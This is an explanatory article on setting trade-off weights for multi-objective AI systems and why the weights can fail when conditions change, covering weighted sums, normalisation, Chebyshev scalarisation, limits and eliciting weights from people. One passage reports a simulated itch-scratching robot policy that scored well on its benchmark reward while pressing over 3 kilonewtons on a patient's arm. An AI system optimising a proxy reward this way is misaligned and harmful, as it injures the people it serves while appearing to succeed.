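# Choosing trade-off weights for AI systems with several objectives, and whether the weights hold when conditions change

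## What trade-off weights do and how a change of conditions can make them wrong

An AI system with several objectives, meaning measurable things it should do well on, needs some way to settle conflicts between them. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive soon, break nothing and use little battery. The usual method is to multiply each objective by a number, its weight, and add up the results, so that the system has a single total to optimise. People set the weights by judgement, by automated search in a simulator, or by both, nearly always under conditions that differ somewhat from those the system later meets. Whether the weights still suit the new conditions depends largely on what they originally represented.

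### The weighted sum

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its subject with several familiar cases, including the choice of how to travel. Suppose a commuter can take a taxi (20 minutes, 12 euros), the subway (35 minutes, 3 euros) or a bus (50 minutes, 4 euros). Each option's list of values, here a time and a price, is its objective vector. The bus is slower and more expensive than the subway, so the subway is the better choice whatever the commuter's priorities are. The subway is said to dominate the bus, which means it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither the taxi nor the subway dominates the other, because the taxi is faster and the subway is cheaper. These two make up the Pareto front, the set of achievable results in which no objective can improve without another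 getting worse.

To choose between them, the commuter also needs to know how much a minute is worth. At 40 cents a minute, the subway's total is 35 × 0.40 + 3 = 17 euros and the taxi's is 20, so the subway is better. At 80 cents, the totals are 31 and 28, so the taxi is better. The totals are equal at 60 cents a minute, because the taxi saves 15 minutes and costs 9 euros more.

A robot or a driving system acts over and over, so what it needs is a policy, a rule by which it chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards, each policy has a vector V of expected totals, one entry per objective, and the weighted sum is

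u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the score. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so Hayes and colleagues can require the weights to be positive and sum to 1. Any rule that turns the list of objective values into a single number is a scalarisation. The weighted sum is the simplest, and others include a hard limit on one objective.

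### Preference weights and tuning weights

The commuter's 40 cents is a preference weight, which is how much one objective is worth against another to the people concerned. If track repairs stretch the subway ride to 60 minutes, the subway's total rises to 27 euros while the taxi's stays at 20, so the taxi becomes the better choice. The commuter's policy, the habit of taking the subway, is now out of date. A minute is still worth 40 cents, so applying the old weight to the new travel times gives the right correction.

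Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) formalize this in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by defining a family of environments that share states and actions but may differ in their dynamics, starting conditions and rewards. Each environment can have its own Pareto front, and the best policy for a fixed set of weights can vary between environments. So even if a preference weight is right, a policy trained on it can fail in a different environment.

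A tuning weight, by contrast, is part of the function the system optimises, and somebody chose it because it gave good results on a separate measure. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two jobs of a reward function. The designer's reward function evaluates behaviour, and the agent's guides its learning or planning. Conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both. If the designer can pick a separate guiding reward function, the best one is whichever leads the agent to behaviour that scores highest under the designer's. Which one is best depends on the agent, the environment and the designer's reward function. A new environment can therefore call for a new guiding reward function even if the designer's goals haven't changed.

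It may seem odd to guide a system by anything other than the real goal. The reason is that real systems have limits, and a different reward can make up for them. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that forages in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. In one version of the experiment the bird could not perceive a worm until it stood on the same square. With the designer's reward as its guide it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, against about 600 for a bird that moved at random. Sorg and colleagues then added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square, and searched for the best pair of weights. They arrived at 0.147 for eating and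 0.989 for novelty, with which the bird ate roughly 7,450 worms per 100,000 steps. (A bird that kept track of the corridors it had already checked managed about 11,530.)

Those two weights compensate for the bird's inability to see the worm, in one particular grid where worms reappear in one particular way. They don't mean that anyone values novelty nearly seven times as much as food. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm and plan far enough ahead to reach it, and the designer's own reward was already the best guide.

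### A robot that picks its speed

A small calculation shows how a tuning weight goes wrong. A robot has to cross a floor and must pick a speed v. The time it takes costs 1/v. Each failure, say a fall, costs 10, and the expected number of failures per crossing is k·v², where k depends on the floor. The true expected cost is then

C(v) = 1/v + 10·k·v²

The 10 in this formula is a preference weight, the price of a failure in units of time. The planner, the piece of software that picks v, has no model of failures. It minimises a stand-in with a penalty on speed:

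P(v) = 1/v + w·v²

Setting the derivative, −1/v² + 2wv, to zero gives v = (1/(2w))^(1/3), so a larger w makes the robot slower.

An engineer now tunes w in a simulator in which k varies from run to run and averages 0.05. The true cost is linear in k, so the mean cost in simulation depends only on the average k and equals 1/v + 0.5·v². An outer loop tries different weights, and an inner loop runs the robot with each weight and measures the mean true cost. The search ends at w = 0.5, where the robot drives at v = 1 and the mean cost is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the lowest that any weight achieves in the simulator.

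Then the robot moves to a slippery floor with k = 0.4. The planner still has w = 0.5, so it picks v = 1. The time cost is 1 as before, but the failure cost is now 10 × 0.4 × 1 = 4, for a total of 5. With w = 4, the planner would have picked v = 0.5. The time cost would have been 2 and the failure cost 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, for a total of 3, the lowest possible on that floor. The difference of 2 is the old weight's regret, which is how much worse a choice does than the best choice for the same conditions.

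The penalty for a failure was 10 throughout. The right tuning weight is 10k, the penalty multiplied by the floor's failure rate k, but tuning recorded only the product, 0.5, and not the factors 10 and 0.05. A planner that contained the failure term explicitly, with k as a quantity to measure, could have used the same penalty of 10 on the slippery floor. In a simulator that held k at 0.05, however, this planner and the tuned one would behave identically, so no amount of testing there would tell them apart. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that, more generally, several reward functions can produce optimal behaviour in all the training environments while only some of them do well in the test environments.

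The robot is a toy, but a theorem from control engineering has the same structure. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, study model predictive control, in which a controller plans some way ahead with a model of the system, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again. They prove that a controller with a wrong model can still act optimally on the real system, provided certain expected values stay finite, if its designer changes the cost it minimises. The modified cost of action a in state s is

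L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·E[V*(ŝ₊)]

Here Q* is the expected total cost, on the real system, of taking action a and acting optimally from then on, and V* is the lowest expected total cost from a given state onward. ŝ₊ is the next state the wrong model predicts, and γ discounts later costs. The controller also needs V* as the cost of the state where its plan ends. The robot makes one decision with nothing after it, so V* drops out and the formula gives 1/v + 10kv², hence w = 10k.

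The theorem largely explains why tuning works, by showing that a well-chosen cost can fully compensate for a bad model. But Q* and V* are those of the real system at the time of tuning, so if the system changes, the cost that corrects for the model generally changes too. With an exact model, the modified cost equals the true cost and contains no correction that could become outdated.

An outdated weight does more harm when conditions change more. On a floor with k = 0.1, twice the simulator's average, the robot with w = 0.5 has a cost of 2.0 where the best possible is 1.89, a loss of about 6 percent. At eight times the average, the loss is 67 percent. Some tuning weights hardly matter even when they are far off. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports on simulated people who learn to use an interface with their arms. In a choice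 reaction task with no penalty on effort, every weight between 0.5 and 100 on a once-per-trial bonus led to 100 percent accuracy, and varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. The results were more sensitive to the balance between effort and distance, and too heavy an effort weight made the simulated person fail the task. These trials varied the weights but not the task conditions, so they show that a roughly chosen weight can be good enough but give little evidence about how it would do in a new environment.

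### Which sort of weight designers write down

Weights in published reward functions often look like preferences but turn out to be tuning weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and for nine of them worked out how much collision risk the weights implied was acceptable. They compared a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. For each reward function, they looked for the chance of success at which attempting the trip scores the same on average as staying parked, and converted that chance into kilometres per collision.

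Seven of the nine functions scored the crash above staying parked. None required driving safer than the estimated record of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old, and even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues exempt it from the comparison. The other eight clearly do not describe what anyone wants from a car on a public road.

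These weights make more sense as settings that got a learning algorithm to work. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues wrote a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Even a low collision penalty can be reasonable, because a policy that still drives badly may learn from a heavy penalty never to move at all. Whether a given penalty works therefore depends on how well the policy already drives, and the chosen weight reflects that condition too. Knox and colleagues warn that such tuning may overfit the reward to the context of the tests, and that its effects in other contexts are unknown.

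Adjusting weights by hand is also hard. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier findings that even four weights in a small, fully tabulated problem are surprisingly difficult to get right. Much recent research gives the job to language models, which do it faster. The model writes a reward function, receives a report on the policy it produced, and revises it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compared such methods and found diminishing returns from extra rounds. The likely explanation it gives is that most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the weights.

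They are also only as good as the measure they are based on. In the same comparison, a policy for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the conditions in which a system is tuned and those in which it is used. For weights, it helps to distinguish stronger disturbances, missing mechanisms and changes in what people want, because each needs a different fix.

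A disturbance is anything that varies from run to run and that the system does not control, such as a push, a delay or the friction of a floor. A simulator may include the right disturbance but make it too weak or too rare. The slippery floor is an example, because the simulator included k but drew it from too low a range. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, treats wrong parameter values as a separate source of error. Friction, mass and inertia are all in the model, but they are hard to measure and can change over time. In principle, the engineer only has to correct the range of k and search again, and the formula w = 10k still holds.

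If a simulator leaves out a mechanism entirely, it has no parameter for that mechanism that could be corrected. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of batteries, which simulators rarely model. A battery's voltage drops under load and varies with the temperature and age of its cells, so the motors deliver less torque than they did in the simulation used to train the controller. Wear and heat in the robot's parts have similar effects.

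Suppose people walk across the real floor where the speed-picking robot works, and the longer the robot takes, the more likely someone is to bump into it. This adds m/v expected failures, so the true cost becomes (1 + 10m)/v + 10kv². With k still at 0.05 and m at 0.7, the best speed is 2 and the right weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0625. The old weight gives a cost of 8.5, when 6 is possible. If an engineer had raised w to 4 as a precaution against slippery floors, the cost would be about 16.1. Widening the range of k in the simulator to cover more slippery floors would raise the weight, but here it needs to fall. Some value of w is always right in this toy example, because the robot chooses only its speed. If it also chose its route, there might be no single w that gave the best behaviour. Whether a change is a stronger disturbance or a missing mechanism also depends on the simulator. For example,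 a film of oil is a missing mechanism only if the simulator has no friction parameter.

When people's wishes change, the preference weight changes even if the world stays the same. Suppose the floor remains at k = 0.05, but the robot's owners come to regard a failure as eight times as bad, which raises the preference weight from 10 to 80. The right tuning weight is now 80 × 0.05 = 4, which gives a cost of 3, while the old tuning weight gives a cost of 5. These figures are the same as for the slippery floor, but finding the right weight now requires asking the owners rather than measuring the floor.

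Hayes and colleagues distinguish changes in preference from changes in a problem's dynamics, and recommend preparing for changes in preference by training a set of policies in advance, each for different weights. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mining company that could break its supply contracts to mine a richer seam. The contractual penalty is known, but the damage to the company's reputation is hard to estimate, so Vamplew and colleagues propose training one policy for each of several possible levels of damage and letting the managers choose. If the managers later change their minds, they can switch to another policy without further training. The set covers only changes in preference, because every policy in it was trained under the mine's original conditions.

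## Scaling the objectives and choosing the rule that combines them

A weight only has meaning together with the unit of its objective. The commuter's 40 cents a minute is the same as 24 euros an hour. If someone starts recording travel times in hours but leaves the weight at 0.40, time will count for one sixtieth as much as the commuter intended.

The range of an objective's values also affects how much it influences the choice of policy. Suppose a delivery robot's trips last between 50 and 52 seconds and use between 100 and 900 joules. With a weight of 1 on each objective, the choice depends almost entirely on energy, even if the designer chose equal weights because time and energy seemed equally important.

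### Three ways to normalise

Normalisation divides each objective f by a typical size s before the weights apply:

score = w₁·f₁/s₁ + w₂·f₂/s₂ + …

f₁ is multiplied by w₁/s₁, its effective weight. Many normalisers also subtract a mean or a minimum, but in a weighted sum this shifts every option's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. The divisor s₁ can be a range the designer fixes in advance, or the range or standard deviation of f₁ across a set of runs.

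*On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) recommends scaling objectives to about the same magnitude, because otherwise the weights can be very misleading. One method it describes is to divide each objective by its range, the difference between its best and worst values on the Pareto front. For the commuter's taxi and subway, the ranges are 15 minutes and 9 euros, so equal weights after scaling make a minute worth 9/15 of a euro, or 60 cents. When track repairs stretch the subway ride to 60 minutes, the range of times grows to 40 minutes, so the same equal weights make a minute worth only 22.5 cents. The bus (50 minutes, 4 euros) now has the best score, although a commuter who values a minute at 40 cents should take the taxi.

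A simulator can distort a weight in the same way. Suppose that in simulation a robot's trip times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the force of its bumps into furniture has a standard deviation of 2 newtons. If engineers divide each objective by its standard deviation and weight the two equally, one newton counts as much as 5 seconds. If they had put more clutter in the simulated corridors, so that the standard deviation of the force was 4 newtons, one newton would have counted as much as 2.5 seconds. The effective weight therefore depends on the simulator's mix of corridors, regardless of how much anyone thinks bumps matter.

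Now the robot moves to a real building where the standard deviation of the force is 8 newtons. If the engineers keep the old divisor, a newton still costs 5 seconds, a figure that reflects the simulator. If they recompute it, a newton costs 1.25 seconds, so bumps become cheaper just as they become more violent. (The same arithmetic applies when developers train a language model on several normalised rewards.)

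Another weakness of observed ranges is that they depend on the most extreme run. Suppose 1,000 simulated trips produce forces between 0 and 12 newtons, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. One more trip at 40 newtons cuts the effective weight by 70 percent if the divisor is the range, but only by about 13 percent if it is the standard deviation.

A fixed range avoids both problems. If the designer sets the ranges at 60 seconds and 20 newtons, equal weights make one newton count as much as 3 seconds in every building. The people concerned should decide whether that rate is right. Miettinen cites a remark by Hobbs that weights should represent the rate at which the decision maker is willing to trade one objective for another. Once someone has stated that rate in seconds per newton, engineers can use any fixed divisor that is numerically convenient, as long as they adjust the weight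 to match.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Even with well-scaled objectives, a weighted sum can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose a system has two objectives, both to be maximized, and can achieve (10, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 10). All three results are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme results always scores at least 5, and (4, 4) is never chosen.

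On a graph, results with the same total lie on a straight line. The line through the two extremes also passes through (5, 5), and (4, 4) lies in a dent below it. If the middle result were (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) argue geometrically that weighted sums reach all parts of the Pareto front only if the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Conversely, the decision theorist Bouyssou notes that any result with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal if the weights are strictly positive.

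The dent also makes the outcome very sensitive to the weights. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the outcome from (0, 10) to (10, 0). An engineer who adjusts w in small steps to find a balanced result will see the behaviour flip from one extreme to the other.

### The Chebyshev rule

The Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the option by the largest product:

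g = max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ)

Here z is the ideal point, which combines the best value each objective can reach on its own. The rule picks the result with the lowest score. In the example, z is (10, 10). With weights of 0.5, each extreme falls short by 10 on one objective and scores 5. The middle result falls short by 6 on both objectives and scores 3, so the rule picks it. The same is true for any weight on the first objective between 0.375 and 0.625.

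Miettinen proves that this rule can reach every Pareto-optimal result, even if the Pareto front has dents, as long as the ideal point is set slightly beyond what is attainable. The proof also gives the weights for reaching a desired result. Each objective's weight is inversely proportional to how far that result falls short of the ideal point on that objective.

The weights no longer mean what they did in the sum, because only the worst shortfall counts. A result of (9, 4) would score 3, the same as (4, 4), though it is better on the first objective and equal on the second. The rule can therefore return results that are only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective, but an alternative may be better on some and equal on the rest.

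Engineers can also get the ideal point wrong. If they believe the first objective can reach 20, the scores of the three results become 5, 8 and 10, and (10, 0) wins with the same equal weights. In small problems they can calculate the ideal point, but Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, note that in deep reinforcement learning it is generally unknown and has to be estimated from data. An ideal point estimated in simulation depends on the simulator, much as a normaliser does.

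A third difficulty is computational. The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, and methods that follow gradients tend to oscillate there. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

g_μ = μ·log Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ)/μ)

For convex problems, getting within ε of the best score takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with the kinked rule and 1/ε with the smooth one. With m objectives, the smooth score exceeds the true maximum by at most μ·log m, so the smoothing parameter μ has to be small. Lower scores are better. At μ = 1, the middle result, (4, 4), scores 3.69 and still beats the extremes, which score 5.01. The better result (9, 4) would score 3.08, which breaks its tie with (4, 4). But at μ = 10, the middle result scores 9.93 and the extremes 9.74, so the rule picks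 an extreme again.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends the method to reinforcement learning and proves that, under certain conditions, the smooth rule can find every Pareto-optimal policy and leaves out those that are only weakly optimal. Kubo and colleagues add that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each set of weights leads to exactly one vector of average results, which changes continuously with the weights as long as none of them gets too close to zero. A small error in the weights then can't flip the system from one extreme to the other, as it can with a weighted sum. They haven't proved this for neural networks.

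Kubo and colleagues also compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions. They ranked the methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of results that a method's policies dominate. Their method's average rank was 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weights. On expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88 with overlapping uncertainty intervals, so that advantage is much less certain. The evaluation varied the preferences but not the conditions, so it measures how well a method covers the front in a familiar environment.

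Weighted sums are still hard to outperform in some applications. Lin and colleagues cite several studies of deep networks trained on many tasks at once. In these studies, more elaborate methods that compute a separate gradient for each objective did not significantly outperform a weighted sum with well-tuned or even random weights.

### Good on average or good every time

A system that may act at random can fill the dent in the trade-off curve on average. If it tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to aim for (10, 0) or (0, 10), its average result is (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Each run, however, still gives 10 on one objective and 0 on the other.

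Whether that matters depends on where the scalarisation u is applied. Suppose the users need both objectives, so that the utility of a result is the smaller of its two values. There are two ways to evaluate a policy whose results V vary from run to run:

- Scalarised expected return, u(E[V]), takes the average result and then its utility. The coin toss gets min(5, 5) = 5 and beats the steady (4, 4), which gets 4.
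- Expected scalarised return, E[u(V)], takes the utility of each run and then the average. Every run of the coin toss has a utility of 0, so it gets 0 and loses to 4.

With a weighted sum, the expected scalarised return and the scalarised expected return are always equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For non-linear utilities, Vamplew and colleagues recommend the first where people care about the outcome of each run, as a patient with one course of treatment does. They recommend the second where people care about the average over many runs, as in a factory that pools a month's output.

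The choice affects which options people see. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* that a Pareto set can be incomplete if decision makers care about individual outcomes. A search that compares only average results would discard the option that always yields (4, 4), because an average of (5, 5) dominates it.

It also affects how much depends on the simulator's mix of conditions. If the weather replaces the coin, a policy might achieve (10, 0) on dry days and (0, 10) on wet ones. In a simulator with equal numbers of both, its average is (5, 5) and the scalarised expected return is 5. In a town where nine days out of ten are dry, the average is (9, 1) and the score drops to 1, while a policy that achieves (4, 4) in any weather still gets 4. Using the expected scalarised return would have ruled out the weather-dependent policy in the simulator.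 But it is also an average over sampled runs, so it would overestimate a policy that did well in one kind of weather if the simulator included too much of that weather.

Non-linear utilities make learning harder. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the reward now and the value of what follows. If the utility is the smaller of two totals, the value of the next reward depends on what the system has already collected. The remedy Vamplew and colleagues describe is to add a record of past rewards to the state the system observes. They also warn about shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning. Under certain conditions, these leave the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but they may change it when a non-linear utility is applied to the combined total. Designers may need to treat them as a separate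 objective.

### Limits and rankings

A designer can set a hard limit on an objective instead of weighting it, and optimise something else. If the system maximises the first objective and the second must be at least 3, (4, 4) is the best of the three results. If the second must be at least 5, the best is (0, 10), and if it must be at least 11, no result qualifies. Miettinen shows that suitable limits can reach every Pareto-optimal result, whatever the shape of the front, but that they can be difficult to choose, because a limit may be so tight that no solution meets it or so loose that it has no effect.

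A limit, too, can apply to the average or to each run. If only the average of the second objective has to reach 3, the system can aim for (10, 0) in 70 percent of runs and (0, 10) in the rest. The average is then (7, 3), which satisfies the limit, even though the second objective is 0 in most runs.

Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the gain in the main objective per unit of loosening when the limit is loosened slightly. In a convex problem, a weighted sum that uses the multiplier as its weight has the same optimum as the problem with the limit. Setting a limit is then equivalent to setting a weight, as long as conditions stay the same.

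Lexicographic order is a stricter rule. The designer ranks the objectives, and the system optimises the most important one, using each lower-ranked objective only to break ties. If the first objective ranks highest, the system prefers (10, 0) to (9.99, 10). Miettinen observes that lower-ranked objectives will very likely have no influence, because exact ties are rare. Ties are even rarer when the values come from noisy simulations, where a chance difference in the fourth decimal place can determine which option the system chooses.

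Target levels make a strict priority order less extreme. If the first objective only needs to reach 4, then (10, 0) and (4, 4) both meet the target, and the system chooses (4, 4) because it scores higher on the second objective. Miettinen discusses this as a form of goal programming, in which the system minimises deviations from the targets in order of priority.

### When conditions get worse

The difference between a fixed weight and a fixed limit shows up once conditions change. Imagine a cleaning robot that works x hours a day in a hall with people in it. The value of its work is 10x − x²/2, so each additional hour adds a little less, and it causes c near-collisions an hour. The manager can give near-collisions a weight of 1, in which case the robot maximises

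10x − x²/2 − c·x

and works 10 − c hours. Or the manager can limit near-collisions to 9 a day. When c = 1, both instructions lead to 9 hours of work and 9 near-collisions. Then the hall becomes more crowded.

| Near-collisions per hour (c) | Weight of 1: hours worked | Weight of 1: near-collisions a day | Limit of 9: hours worked | Limit of 9: near-collisions a day | Multiplier of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
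| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 2.25 | 9 | 1.94 |

With the weight, the robot works somewhat less but near-collisions still rise from 9 to 24, whereas the limit holds them at 9 and the robot loses three quarters of its hours. If the hall also needs at least 3 hours of cleaning a day, there will be at least 12 near-collisions at c = 4, so the limit can't be met. The manager must then relax one of the two requirements, and the robot needs instructions for the meantime. A lexicographic order that ranks near-collisions first would have kept the robot parked from the start, unless the 3 hours were compulsory.

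The right behaviour depends on what the 1 and the 9 stood for. If a near-collision really is as bad as losing one unit of cleaning value, the weight of 1 is a preference weight and the rise to 24 is the best available compromise. At c = 2 the limit would then lose about 6 units a day, because the net value is 25.9 with the limit and 32 with the weight. If 9 is a legal maximum, the weight of 1 was a tuning weight that happened to satisfy the law when c was 1. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which a mining company's hard constraint to honour its supply contracts may be too strict if the managers would break them for a large enough gain.

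A fixed weight can't be relied on to enforce the limit, because the weight needed to do so changes. In the table, the multiplier that keeps near-collisions at 9 starts at 1, rises to 2.75, then falls to 1.94. If engineers calculate a multiplier in simulation and then freeze it, it becomes an ordinary tuning weight, with the same weakness as the penalty on the speed-picking robot.

These figures all assume that the robot knows c. If it still plans with c = 1 in a hall where c is 2, it works 9 hours under either instruction and causes 18 near-collisions. The limit protects people only if the robot, or someone supervising it, counts the near-collisions that actually happen.

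## Setting weights from people's judgements

Somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay a softer bump is worth. The easiest way to set this trade-off is to ask the people concerned directly, and decision analysis, the study of structured methods for making choices, offers a lot of guidance on how to word the question. Asking people to compare pairs of behaviours takes more effort, and training a range of policies for them to choose from takes even more.

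### Swing weighting

Suppose a hospital has three candidate policies for a delivery robot, with these results in simulation:

| Policy | Trip time (seconds) | Force of bumps (newtons) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 12 | 450 |
| Middle | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Careful | 110 | 2 | 500 |

A facilitator asks the staff to imagine a robot that matches the worst candidate policy on every objective, with trips of 110 seconds, bumps of 12 newtons and 500 joules of energy. The staff then choose which objective they would move to its best value if they could move only one. They choose force, so the swing from 12 to 2 newtons gets 100 points. They think the swing from 110 to 60 seconds is worth half as much and the swing from 500 to 400 joules a tenth as much, so those get 50 and 10 points. Each policy gets points in proportion to how much of each swing it achieves. The middle policy gets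 30 for time, 70 for force and 10 for energy, a total of 110. The careful policy gets 100 in total and the fast one 55.

The UK government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends this procedure, which is known as swing weighting. The points also imply exchange rates between objectives. A newton of force is worth 10 points and a second of time is worth 1 point, so a newton is worth 10 seconds. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls such a rate a value trade-off.

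A shorter question, such as how important safety is compared with speed, is flawed because it mentions no amounts. The guide gives the example of a family buying a car. If all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in the choice between them, even though it is important.

The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose the staff give safety 100 points, time 50 and energy 10, and then the hospital drops the fast policy, which nobody wanted. The remaining policies differ by only 3 newtons and 30 seconds. If the staff keep their points, the careful policy scores 100 and the middle one 60, so the choice switches to the careful policy, although neither policy has changed. A newton now counts as much as 20 seconds. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* gives a correction for linear scores: multiply each weight by its objective's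 new range divided by the old one. The weights become 30, 30 and 10, and the middle policy leads by 10 points, as before.

People do not reliably adjust their weights on their own when the range of options changes. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range at all. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights, but by less than the theory requires. In another experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, swing weights and explicit trade-offs responded to the range significantly more than direct ratings did. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggest that people have a plausible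 range in mind when they rate importance, and see no reason to change their answer when the list of options changes slightly. That may well be true, but an engineer who doesn't know that range still can't convert the rating into seconds per newton.

Swing weighting has problems too. Fischer also found that it gave less weight to the most important attribute than explicit trade-offs did, so two careful methods can disagree. This is a reason to check whether a modest change in the weights would change the choice. In the government guide's four-criterion example, raising one weight from 50 to 60 percent and lowering two others by 5 points each swaps the top two options.

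### Inferring weights from comparisons

Many people would rather say which of two behaviours they prefer than put a number on a newton. A program can infer weights from such answers if it assumes some link between weights and choices. (The same kind of inference can start from a reward that a designer has already tuned.) The usual assumption is a logistic model, also called the Bradley–Terry model:

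P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·φ(A) − w·φ(B))))

Here φ(A) lists behaviour A's measured features, such as its time and force, and w·φ(A) is their weighted sum. If the two behaviours have equal sums, the person is equally likely to choose either, and the choice becomes more predictable as the difference grows. Doubling all the weights makes the answers more predictable but doesn't change which behaviour is better. The preference therefore depends on the ratios between the weights, while their overall size reflects how consistently the person answers.

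Suppose a nurse may value a 1-newton reduction in force at 5, 10 or 20 seconds per trip, and the program starts by giving these three rates equal probability. In answer to the program's first question, she says she would not accept 15 more seconds per trip to reduce the force by 1 newton. If a difference worth 5 seconds counts as one unit in the exponent, the model gives that answer a probability of 88 percent at the lowest rate, 73 percent at the middle one and 27 percent at the highest. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three rates become 47, 39 and 14 percent.

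The logistic model allows for mistakes, so her answer makes rates above 15 less likely without ruling them out. With more objectives, each answer does the same to all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights.

The best next question is one for which the remaining candidate rates predict different answers. The program could ask whether the nurse would accept 30 more seconds to reduce the force by 4 newtons. The probability that she would say yes is 12 percent at a rate of 5, 88 percent at 10, and nearly 100 percent at 20. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit of information. This one would provide 0.54 bits on average, whereas repeating the first question would provide 0.14. A question about a policy that is both slower and rougher would provide almost nothing, because she would reject it at any of the three rates. The program can calculate the average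 information for many possible pairs and ask about the pair that would provide the most.

Even a close estimate of a user's weights can lead to poor behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, consider a robot that steers along curves and a user who gives path length and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) weights of 0.5 each. They compare two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), that are equally close to the true weights. In one scene, the first estimate loses 0.08 units of reward and the second loses 0.52. When the robot has to reach a different goal, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. The user's preferences stay the same, but each set of weights produces different paths in the two scenes.

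Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that an inexact estimate, however close to the true weights, can lose an unlimited amount of reward in some problem. Because this is a worst case, they also measured how well good results carry over from training scenes to test scenes. They drew weights at random, treated some as the user's and others as estimates, and compared the share of the best possible reward that each estimate achieved in the two sets of scenes. The average correlation between the two shares was 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a driving simulation and 0.80 for an arm that serves drinks. Many of the random estimates were poor, so weights learned from actual answers might do better. Still, good behaviour in the scene where people answered the questions is weak evidence that the weights are right for other scenes.

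### What recent proofs assume about the people who answer

Two recent papers connect comparisons to the Pareto front, and both depend on strong assumptions. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume a teacher who can compare any two stretches of behaviour under any given set of weights, and whose answers are transitive and don't change over time. They prove that, if the stretches are long enough, comparisons under every set of weights are enough to find the whole Pareto front, provided it has no dents. If the teacher instead compares behaviours on one objective at a time, the answers can show which policies dominate which, so the method can also find a front with dents. The paper also proves that a reward model that agrees with the teacher on every comparison leads to the same best policy as the teacher's judgements.

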